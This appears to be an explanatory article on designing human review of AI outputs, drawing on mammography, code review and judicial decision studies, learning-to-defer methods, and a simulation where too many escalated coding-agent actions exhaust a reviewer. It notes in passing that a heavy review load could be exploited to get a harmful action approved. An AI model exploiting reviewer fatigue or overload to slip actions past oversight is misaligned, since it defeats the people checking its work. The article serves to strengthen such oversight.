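The position of a planted error in a queue may affect whether reviewers catch it. Reviewers might be more likely to miss an error near the end of a batch, just after they have flagged something else, or among items of a different kind. The best experiments on position come from mammogram reading and code review, and their results differ.

### Two mammogram readers in opposite orders

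In England, two specialists read each woman's screening mammograms, working through batches of about 35 women. If readers tire during a batch and both read it in the same order, both will be at their weakest on the last women. Reversing one reader's order should prevent that. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this idea, called CO-OPS. For each of 37,688 batches at 46 screening centres, software randomly chose whether the two readers used the same order or opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

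Reversing the order for one of the two readers made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 5,272 of 596,642 women (0.88%) when they worked in opposite orders and in 5,212 of 597,505 (0.87%) when they worked in the same order. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain that the researchers had expected from older records. Similar shares of women were called back for more tests (4.14% and 4.17%), and the two readers disagreed about similar shares (3.43% and 3.48%). At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the 16 centres that concealed it had the same detection rates of 0.88% and 0.87%.

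The most likely reason is that there was no decline in detection to offset. An individual reader's odds of detecting a cancer were nearly the same on the 40th case as on the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% interval 0.929 to 1.048). The share of women an individual reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

Reversing the order would have added little even if detection had declined sharply. Suppose each reviewer's hit rate falls steadily from 80% on the first item to 60% on the last, and the two reviewers miss errors independently. The table shows the chance that at least one of them catches an error.

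| Item's place in the first reviewer's order | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 92% |
| Middle | 91% | 91% |
| Last | 84% | 92% |
| Average over the batch | 90.7% | 91.3% |

When reviewers work through the queue in opposite orders, detection improves for items at the end and worsens somewhat for those at the start, but the average rises by only 0.7 points. If detection falls at a constant rate across the queue, as it does here, the gain equals twice the variance of the miss rate across positions, so it is small unless the fall is steep.

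Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, later reanalysed the trial data with three more years of follow-up, which revealed cancers that both readers had missed. They found no decline in the hit rate over 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours, but the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. A stricter criterion for recall would normally lower the hit rate as well. The researchers suggest that readers start out recalling women on such slight evidence that the cases they later stop recalling are hardly ever cancers.

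### Later files in a code review

Code review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from 138 Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests.

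Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed defects, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review a change with five files, and hid one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. One was an unhandled corner case that denied customers at membership level 2 their discount. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. The corner case was in the first file for about half the participants and in the last file for the others.

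Participants found the corner case 61% of the time when it came first and 36% of the time when it came last, a 64% reduction in the odds. For the missing "break", the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two effects do not differ reliably, so these results don't show that position matters for one defect and not the other. Combining the defects is more informative, since every participant had one at each end of the list. Of the participants who found only one defect, 34 found the first and 16 found the last.

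Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects, so asking reviewers is a poor way to detect position effects.

Evidence from real projects is weaker. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it was a bug fix. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth. But only large changes have a thirtieth file, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of size. The measure also probably counts a good deal of routine maintenance as missed bugs, since it flags more than half of all files.

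The experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. A mammogram reader has to record a decision about every woman, whereas a code reviewer gives one verdict on the whole change and can skim the last file undetected. Files in a change also depend on one another, unlike mammograms from different women, so the code reviewer may have to remember the first four while reading the fifth. The readers in CO-OPS were specialists who each read at least 5,000 cases a year, while Fregnan and colleagues recruited participants online and could not control how much effort they made.

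Reviewing a queue of separate AI answers, each with its own "approve" and "reject" buttons, resembles reading mammograms. Reviewing a long AI-written report or a coding agent's change to 20 files is more like reviewing a pull request, and reviewers are more likely to miss problems in the last pages or files. Requiring a decision on each file or chapter might reduce that risk. Rahman and colleagues suggest a milder option, an indicator of how much attention each file has had.

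### When cases are not in random order

Position effects in ordinary work records can be misleading, because the people who arrange a queue often know something about its contents. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 mammogram readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. The radiologists flagged 93.2% of the cancers among the first three cases in a batch, but only 83.7% of those after the 66th. (These figures leave out cancers that both readers missed.)

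Cancer was also much more common among the first three cases. The researchers think colleagues had sometimes told the radiologist about suspicious images, which the radiologist then read first. The way people chose the first cases accounted for most of the apparent decline. When the researchers excluded the first three cases and adjusted for time of day and weekday, the hit rate fell only from 88.6% at the tenth case to 87.7% at the 60th.

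The same problem affects a study of parole rulings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It found that the share of favourable rulings by Israeli judges dropped from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The paper cautiously suggests that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they default to refusing parole. People often cite it as evidence that hungry judges are harsh.

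Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that Danziger's team did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

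Glöckner also showed that a decline could appear even if cases arrived in random order and the judge never tired. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to finish before lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long, and the long cases are more often the favourable ones. In his simulation, 36% of all cases deserve parole. With five minutes left, 12% of those cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the others. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is therefore

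(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The postponed cases then open the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings there. This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges did not know its details. Without such foresight, the simulation still produced a smaller drop of about 15%, because the original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session. The parole data cannot show how much of the decline, if any, came from fatigue, although Glöckner did not prove that judges managed their time this way.

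Analyses of AI review logs can make the same mistake. If reviewers put off long transcripts until after lunch, and long transcripts contain more violations, the flag rate will fall before lunch and jump afterwards even if detection never changes. Random order removes this bias only if reviewers can't skip items. CO-OPS offers a further check because it placed the same women early for one reader and late for the other. Recall rates fell as reading went on in both orders, so differences between the women cannot explain the fall.

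### The decision just before

People also seem reluctant to make the same decision twice in a row. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) measured this among US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires.

Asylum judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Among judges who neither granted nor denied nearly every case, the difference was 3.3 points when both cases came on the same day and were of the same legal type. These judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials. The overall grant rate was 29%. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, but no one could check whether a given decision was correct.

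In each session of a field experiment, loan officers judged six old applications in random order, and the researchers knew which loans had been repaid. Officers whose pay rewarded approvals regardless of quality were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan just after approving another. Among those with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points, which implies that the sequence alone reversed about 9% of their decisions. The difference in this group shrank to 5 points when pay depended on accuracy.

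NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) includes an analysis of umpires' calls on 1.5 million pitches at which the batter did not swing. Among pitches in the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is less obvious.

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after one good application they expect a bad one. The researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, which could produce much the same pattern by making an average application look poor beside an excellent one.

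The effect of one decision on the next would probably matter little in a queue where errors are rare. The reviewer in the earlier example flags 575 of 10,000 outputs, so about 6% of items follow a flag. Suppose that flagging one output cuts the chance of flagging a faulty one straight afterwards by 19%, the same proportional drop as after two asylum grants. The hit rate on those items would fall from 80% to 65%, but the overall hit rate would fall by less than one percentage point. The effect matters more when decisions split about evenly, as they do when raters choose between two answers.

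Shuffling does not remove this dependence, since the loan officers showed it with files in random order. It does stop the same item from always following the same neighbour, so the resulting mistakes average out across reviewers. The effect was weaker when loan officers were paid more for accuracy or spent more time on each file, and among more experienced loan officers and judges.

### Batches of similar items

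Grouping similar cases seems to reduce false alarms among medical readers. AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification* describes a comparison in which radiologists who read each mammogram while the patient waited asked for 20% more additional images than those who read in batches. The immediate readers found cancer in 0.49% of women and the batch readers in 0.43%, a difference that was not statistically significant. EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis* reports a similar benefit for newer three-dimensional mammograms.

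Batch reading also removes interruptions and the presence of an anxious patient, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of similarity. The selection problem applies here too. In the Norwegian data, radiologists raised false alarms on 11.7% of the cases they read singly and 3.5% of those in batches of more than 120. But they found 13 times as many cancers per reading among the single cases, which suggests that someone had picked them out as suspicious.

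In the asylum data, the tendency to decide a case the opposite way from the previous one was about three times as strong when both applicants had the same nationality. Batching near-identical AI outputs could strengthen the same tendency in reviewers, but the small effect calculated above suggests that this is no reason to give up batching.

Grouping may also help by reducing how often reviewers switch tasks. Laboratory experiments generally find that people are slower, and often less accurate, on the first trial after a switch. Those trials last around a second, so the delay is trivial for someone who spends a minute on each output, but rebuilding an understanding of a case may take far longer. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 57.6% said that alphabetical order increased context switching and added to fatigue. These are opinions, but they suggest that files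 or messages should stay together when a reviewer needs one to understand another.

The best batch size is less clear. The most familiar advice for code review is to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour. It comes from a study of reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The study counted the defects reviewers reported per thousand lines. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so these figures are not hit rates, and large changes might contain fewer defects per line.

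Rahman and colleagues found that each extra file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. Ten extra files would cut those odds by about 60%. Yet by their measure, missed bugs were least common in changes of around ten files and more common in smaller and larger ones. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, but they warn against treating ten files as a target.

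### Looking for one kind of error at a time

A reviewer can also group the work by what to look for. People searching an image compare objects with a mental picture of the target, called a template. Searching with two templates at once is often slower and less accurate than two separate searches for the same targets, according to *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*. The disadvantage grows as the targets become less alike and more of the other objects fall between them in appearance. Baggage screeners face an extreme version of this problem because they must look for threats that vary widely in appearance and are hard to predict, as Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*.

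Errors in AI text can differ from each other at least as much as guns and explosives do. A reviewer checks for wrong figures by comparing numbers with a source, but checks for omissions by reading the source and looking for what the summary left out. It seems reasonable to expect reviewers to do worse when they check for both at once, but the experiments used pictures, and no one appears to have measured this effect in people reviewing AI output.

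Separate checks can lead reviewers to miss more errors through the prevalence effect, because the errors sought in each check are rarer. If 4% of outputs contain an error, divided equally among four kinds, a reviewer looking for one kind faces a prevalence of 1%. By the ideal-criterion formula, a reviewer with a d' of 2.49 who wants to minimise mistakes would then catch 27% of errors rather than 49%. Concentrating on one kind would have to raise d' to about 3.0 to bring the hit rate back to 49%. The hit rate would fall less for reviewers who understand that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

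### A schedule for 400 outputs

Suppose two reviewers must check 400 AI-written summaries for wrong figures, unsupported claims, omissions and private data. Software shuffles the summaries and splits them into four sets of 100. In each session, a reviewer checks one set for one kind of error. If each check takes 20 seconds, a session lasts about 33 minutes, within the 30 to 40 minutes that the baggage-screening studies support for work at a moderate pace.

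| Sessions | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Wrong figures: A, B, C, D | Private data: D, C, B, A |
| 5–8 | Unsupported claims: A, B, C, D | Omissions: D, C, B, A |
| 9–12 | Omissions: A, B, C, D | Unsupported claims: D, C, B, A |
| 13–16 | Private data: A, B, C, D | Wrong figures: D, C, B, A |

The second reviewer also reads the summaries in each set in reverse order, so the first reviewer's first check of 1,600 is the second reviewer's last. Neither reviewer sees the other's decisions, and a third person settles disagreements.

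Shuffling the queue makes the results interpretable. If hit rates for the same kind of error fall between early and late sessions, the team knows the fall didn't happen because someone put the easy summaries first. The Norwegian and parole data show how misleading an unshuffled queue can be. Summaries that make sense only together, such as several about one customer, should be kept as a single item, and urgent ones may have to go first.

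Checking for one kind of error at a time is the slowest option. At 20 seconds a check, each reviewer needs 8.9 hours, compared with 6.7 hours for a single pass that checks for all four kinds at a minute per summary. The evidence for separate checks comes from picture searches and may not carry over to text. Reviewers will also read every summary four times, and may be skimming from memory by the fourth. A team could try both methods on summaries with planted errors before committing to the slower one.

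The evidence for adding a second reviewer is stronger. AHRQ's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms from CO-OPS, in which a second reading led to more detected cancers and fewer women called back. Giving the two reviewers opposite orders is easy in software, although some CO-OPS readers found it awkward because they had to reverse their paperwork. Judging by the CO-OPS evidence, opposite orders won't increase the total number of errors caught, but they could help catch errors in the last summaries if these reviewers turn out to behave more like the code reviewers.

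If the team doesn't have time for 16 sessions each, one reviewer can check all 400 summaries for wrong figures and unsupported claims while the other checks for omissions and private data. This takes 4.4 hours each and keeps the searches separate, but only one person looks for each kind of error. If each reviewer catches 80% of the errors they look for and misses are independent, the team would catch 80% of errors instead of 96%. Having both reviewers check every summary once for all four kinds of error takes 6.7 hours each. It would catch more errors than dividing the kinds between them, unless the combined search lowers each reviewer's hit rate below about 55%.

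## Choosing which outputs people review

Two people can check all 400 summaries in the schedule above, but most AI systems produce more. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, so software has to select which ones people review.

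### Scores and thresholds

As with the chat transcripts described earlier, a classifier usually scores each output and holds those above a threshold for a reviewer, whose decision overrides the classifier's. The rest go out unread, except perhaps for a small random sample. Content platforms often set two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper one and keeps posts that score below the lower one, and people judge those in between.

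Suppose a classifier with a d' of 2.17 screens the queue of 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. The table shows three possible thresholds.

| Sound outputs flagged | Outputs in the queue | Errors in the queue | Prevalence in the queue | Errors nobody reads | Prevalence among unread outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 143 | 44 | 31% | 56 | 0.57% |
| 5% | 565 | 70 | 12% | 30 | 0.32% |
| 20% | 2,071 | 91 | 4.4% | 9 | 0.11% |

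With the middle threshold, the reviewer reads 6% of the outputs and sees 70% of the errors. Errors are twelve times as common in the queue as before, which should make the reviewer more willing to flag. The other 30 errors don't appear in the reviewer's records.

At the strictest threshold, the queue is short and nearly a third of its items are faulty, but the number of unread errors almost doubles. A manager who judges the filter by the share of its flags that are correct will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

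Filtering also raises the prevalence of fraud among the cases that analysts review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. When the filter was set to flag 5% of legitimate applications, about 11% of the alerts that analysts saw were fraud, compared with under 6% when it was set to flag 15%.

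### Which item to review first

The items above the threshold still have to be put in order. The usual options are to sort them by risk (the chance of an error), expected harm (that chance multiplied by the damage), uncertainty or time of arrival. These can produce completely different orders. In the example below, one unit of harm is the harm done by blocking a sound output.

| Output | Chance of an error | Harm if a faulty one goes out | Expected harm if released | Expected harm if blocked | Arrived |
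|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional message | 95% | 2 | 1.90 | 0.05 | Second |
| Reply to a complaint | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Third |
| Advice on a drug dose | 10% | 50 | 5.00 | 0.90 | Fourth |
| Meeting summary | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | First |

Ordering by risk puts the promotional message first, expected harm the drug advice, uncertainty the reply to the complaint, and arrival the meeting summary.

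The best way to order the queue depends on what happens to items that nobody reviews. If they are all released, a review prevents the harm in the "released" column, so it makes sense to order by expected harm. If the software can also block outputs, it will take whichever action has the lower expected harm, and a review prevents only that smaller harm. This is 0.90 for the drug advice, 0.50 for the complaint and 0.05 for the promotional message, which the software can safely block without review. Ordering by risk therefore uses reviewers' time on the cases that the software can most easily decide.

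Ranking items by uncertainty works well when mistakes on all items are about equally harmful. Reviewing items in order of arrival doesn't account for harm, but no item waits forever behind more urgent ones. A team can combine the rules by sorting items into a few bands of expected harm and working through each band in order of arrival.

Sorting items by score puts most of the errors at the start of a session, so a team that wants to compare early and late hit rates has to shuffle the items within each score band.

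### Learning to defer

If people review every item above a threshold on the software's score, they may not do better than the software on all of them, because some items are hard for people too. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also estimate how likely the person is to be right, and hand over an item only when the person is more likely to be right than the software.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. It trains a classifier h, which gives an answer, and a rejector r, which equals 1 if the item goes to a person and 0 if the classifier decides. The objective is to make the following as small as possible on average:

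(1 − r(x)) × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × 1[m ≠ y]

Here x is the item, y the correct answer and m the person's answer. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the total simply counts mistakes by whoever decided. The best rule is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the classifier's probability for its most likely answer

Suppose a classifier gives a 60% probability that a transcript breaks the rules. If reviewers judge such transcripts correctly 80% of the time, the system should send it to a reviewer. If the transcript is in a language the reviewers read poorly, and they are right only 55% of the time, the classifier should decide, even though its confidence is still 60%.

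This rule ignores how much work people can do. Alves and colleagues point out that if one expert were better than the software and every colleague on all items, the rule would send everything to that expert. Their method, DeCCaF, adds limits on workload. It can also weight a missed fraud more heavily than a wrongly rejected application, about 17.5 times as heavily in the main setting.

DeCCaF first uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each application is fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly, and it can learn this from past applications that only one analyst saw. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch to maximise the total probability of correct decisions, weighted by cost. Each application gets exactly one decision-maker, and no analyst gets more applications than their limit.

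When capacity is limited, assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than giving each case in turn to the best available analyst. Suppose two analysts can take one case each. The first is right 95% of the time on case A and 90% on case B, and the second is right 90% of the time on A and 60% on B. Giving A to the first analyst leaves B to the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.80.

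Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios. Its decisions cost 8.4% less on average. In the main setting with the 5% filter, the cost per 100 alerts (counting a missed fraud as 1) was 3.4 for DeCCaF, 3.6 for an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.6 for the classifier alone. In one scenario DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, because the second model could not predict which analysts would be right. A formula generated the analysts' errors, and real analysts may be harder to predict.

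This kind of routing also distorts reviewers' scores. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's accuracy will fall and a weaker colleague's may rise. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new training data.

### When a backlog builds up

DeCCaF fixes the number of cases in advance. On a platform, posts arrive in bursts, reviewer availability varies, and a harmful post does damage while it waits for review. Lykouris and Weng model this as a queue. Each post belongs to a type that the software can recognise, such as posts containing a certain word. Its harm per period is unknown until someone reviews it, and negative harm means the post is benign. Each post attracts views for a limited lifetime, and some types take longer to review than others.

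The goal is to minimise the total harm from leaving bad posts up and taking good ones down. No policy can reduce this harm to zero, since reviewers can't read everything. Lykouris and Weng therefore measure a policy by its average regret, which is how much more harm it results in per period than an idealised plan with the same number of reviewers.

Their algorithm, BACID, begins with the value of a review. For each type, let r be the expected loss per period if software makes the better of its two choices, keeping or removing. Multiplying r by the post's lifetime ℓ gives the loss that a review could avoid. BACID sends the post to the queue if

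β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting and β is a constant. The bar for entry therefore rises as the queue grows and falls when reviewers have time to spare. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest backlog, after giving extra weight to types that are quick to review.

Ranking posts by r can give a very different order from ranking them by closeness to a threshold. For example, harm might follow a bell curve for two types of post, with an average of −1 (mildly benign) and a standard deviation of 5 for the first type, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the second. Then r is about 1.5 for the first type and 0.4 for the second. If people reviewed only posts with borderline averages, they would choose the second type, though a review of the first is worth almost four times as much.

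Lykouris and Weng prove that if a platform relies on software alone or on people alone, regret grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays up. Under BACID, it grows no faster than the square root of that time, so if posts stayed up 100 times as long, the bound would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold. In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, and they could review at most about 63% of the posts. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five policies that ignored the backlog did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changing number of reviewers.

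In that simulation, the software was given the distribution of harm within each type. When it has to learn this from reviewers' decisions, it can keep passing over a type and never learn about it. In another simulation, 95% of the posts of one type were harmful, but they had short lifetimes, and posts from another type's longer queue always went to reviewers first. Nobody reviewed any posts of the harmful type, so the software never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving a priority place, one post at a time, for types whose estimated harm was still uncertain.

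The model also assumes that reviewers never make a mistake. Congestion makes their decisions late but no less accurate.

### Reviewers who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how much work they have already done. Accuracy rises over the first few items as the person warms up, then falls in an S-shaped curve to a minimum level. After the warm-up, each item the system sends to the person makes them less likely to judge later ones correctly, so the system can't decide whether to send each item separately.

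Their method, FALCON, maximises the number of correct decisions over a session of 100 or 200 images, subject to a lower and an upper limit on the person's workload. It learns by trial and error in thousands of simulated sessions. At each step the program receives the image and a count of the items the person has handled, chooses who decides, and gets a reward if the answer is correct. If it gives the person too many or too few items, a penalty grows until the workload is back within the limits.

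Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, averaging accuracy over all possible splits of the work between person and software. FALCON scored 74.0 on a set of everyday objects, compared with 71.0 for the best earlier method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. Its lead depended on how the simulated people tired. When they tired quickly and FALCON hadn't trained on their fatigue pattern, it led by 4.2 points. When they stayed accurate throughout, it led by 2.5 points, or by only 0.8 if all the methods had trained on that pattern.

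How useful this is depends on whether real reviewers tire in the same way. In the "rapid fatigue" condition, accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images. Zhang and colleagues supported the realism of their curves with a 1997 study in which radiologists' hit rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the much larger CO-OPS trial found no decline over 200 cases, and the airport screeners in the laboratory experiment lost no sensitivity in an hour. A system designed for steep fatigue would take work away from such reviewers while they were still doing it well.

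Mou and colleagues' rejector learns how a person's accuracy tends to change over a session instead of assuming a particular curve. It also uses feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it with the actual answers of three people whose accuracy had drifted while labelling 200 photographs each. The combined system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one using a method that ignored time, although the last gain could be chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned time pattern, and withholding the feedback in simulations lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. In a working queue, such feedback exists only for items that the person handled and someone later verified. A system that has stopped sending work to a tired reviewer therefore gets no feedback showing that the reviewer has recovered.

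### A simulation of too many escalations

Because reviewers get tired, asking them to check more could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explores this for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and counted 83 as dangerous because they needed approval or should be blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a person.

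Treating that person as infallible, and a wrongly allowed blocked action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cheapest policy was to escalate nearly everything. Turan then replaced the infallible reviewer with one whose reliability depends on the number of actions already reviewed, l:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, and r_min, the lowest possible reliability, is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per action, to 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

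| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula explains most of these numbers. If the software escalates all 125 actions and capacity is 25, the reviewer sees the last 60 after reliability has hit its floor, when they miss four dangerous actions in five. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, the reviewer would miss 52% of them. Turan gets 57%, presumably because more of them came late in the sequence. Escalating 64% sends the reviewer 80 actions, only 15 of them after reliability has hit its floor. If the dangerous actions are again spread evenly, the reviewer misses about 36% of those in the queue, and the ones the software didn't escalate bring the total missed to 42%.

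This is a simulation and did not measure people approving actions. Turan acknowledges that its main result, that safety is best somewhere below full escalation, follows from the assumption that reviewers' reliability keeps falling as work accumulates. If reliability stayed at 100%, escalating everything would let no dangerous action through. The simulation also assumes a very steep fall of two points with each action, whereas the first field study of airport screeners found a fall of two points over sessions of up to 30 minutes.

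Even in the model, escalating fewer actions is only one way to catch more of the dangerous ones. Five reviewers who took 25 actions each would catch them all. Putting the 83 dangerous actions first would also help, since a single reviewer would then miss 37% of them instead of 52%. A live agent's actions come in a fixed order, but a team that reviews logs afterwards could put the riskiest first.

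Whatever the exact shape of the decline, each harmless action that reaches a reviewer takes time and attention that a dangerous one may need. Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also exploit a heavy review load.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI triage in breast cancer screening, randomising 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, software scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms without AI.

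At least one person read every woman's images, and the software decided only which images got a second reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the women in the AI group had a single reader. That works out to 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%, and the trial measured 44%.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which also include the cancers that screening missed. These are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

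| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. That range rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers set in advance for calling the new method no worse. The rise in the hit rate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). Because the false alarm rate was the same in both groups, a looser criterion can't explain the rise. Treating each arm as a single reviewer gives a d' of about 2.8 for the old method and 3.0 for the new one.

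Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 may have been tumours that a later screening would have found, or some that would never have caused harm. The European panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it regards finding them as a real benefit.

MASAI supports using scores to decide how much human attention an item gets, but it doesn't test leaving low-scoring items unread. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* summarises an earlier study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, in which dropping the lowest-scoring mammograms cut the workload by 17% but would have left 1% of the exams with cancer unread. The reduction in workload was much smaller than in MASAI.

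### Showing the score to the reviewer

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software in MASAI also gave radiologists decision support while they read. Reducing the number of readings would hardly raise the hit rate by itself, so this support probably accounts for much of the gain. The trial made both changes at once, so it can't separate their effects.

A reviewer who can see an output's score learns how common errors are among similar outputs. In the example with the middle threshold, 12% of flagged outputs and 0.32% of the rest contain errors. Suppose the usual reviewer, with a d' of 2.49 and a criterion of 0.40, learns which group an output belongs to and adjusts the criterion to the value given by the ideal formula.

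| | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any output, score hidden | 80% | 5% |
| Flagged output, score shown | 97% | 28% |
| Unflagged output, score shown | 65% | 2% |

On flagged outputs, this reviewer catches nearly every error but also raises many more false alarms. The reviewer misses more errors in unflagged outputs, so human review adds the least protection against the errors that the software has already missed.

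The adjustment makes sense only if the reviewer's evidence is separate from the software's. If both react to the same clumsy sentence, a reviewer who reads the sentence and also takes the score into account counts the same evidence twice. After months of accurate scores, people may also stop carefully checking outputs with low scores.

Teams can instead hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of mammograms, two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and the software acted as a third reader. Images above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked them, and this worked better than conventional reading. Kunar's mammogram experiments also supported showing highlights only after people had searched for themselves. For short AI outputs, recording a first answer before revealing the score adds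 little work and lets the team measure how often the score changes people's minds. Reviewers of long transcripts may need to see the suspicious passage from the start, because they might not otherwise find it in the time they have.

### Sampling the outputs that nobody flagged

Reviewers can't tell how many errors the filter misses by reading only flagged outputs. In MASAI, a trial of AI-supported breast screening, researchers could eventually assess misses using interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings when women with symptoms went to a doctor. Most faulty AI outputs produce no such signal, so someone has to read a random sample of all unflagged outputs.

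If the sample turns out to be clean, the error rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a clean sample of n items would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3 / n

For 300 clean items, the limit is 1%. In the example, 1% of the 9,435 unflagged outputs would be 94 errors, more than the 70 the filter caught, so the team could conclude only that the filter finds at least 43% of errors. It actually finds 70% and misses 30 errors, and a sample of 300 unflagged outputs has a 38% chance of containing none of those 30. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items.

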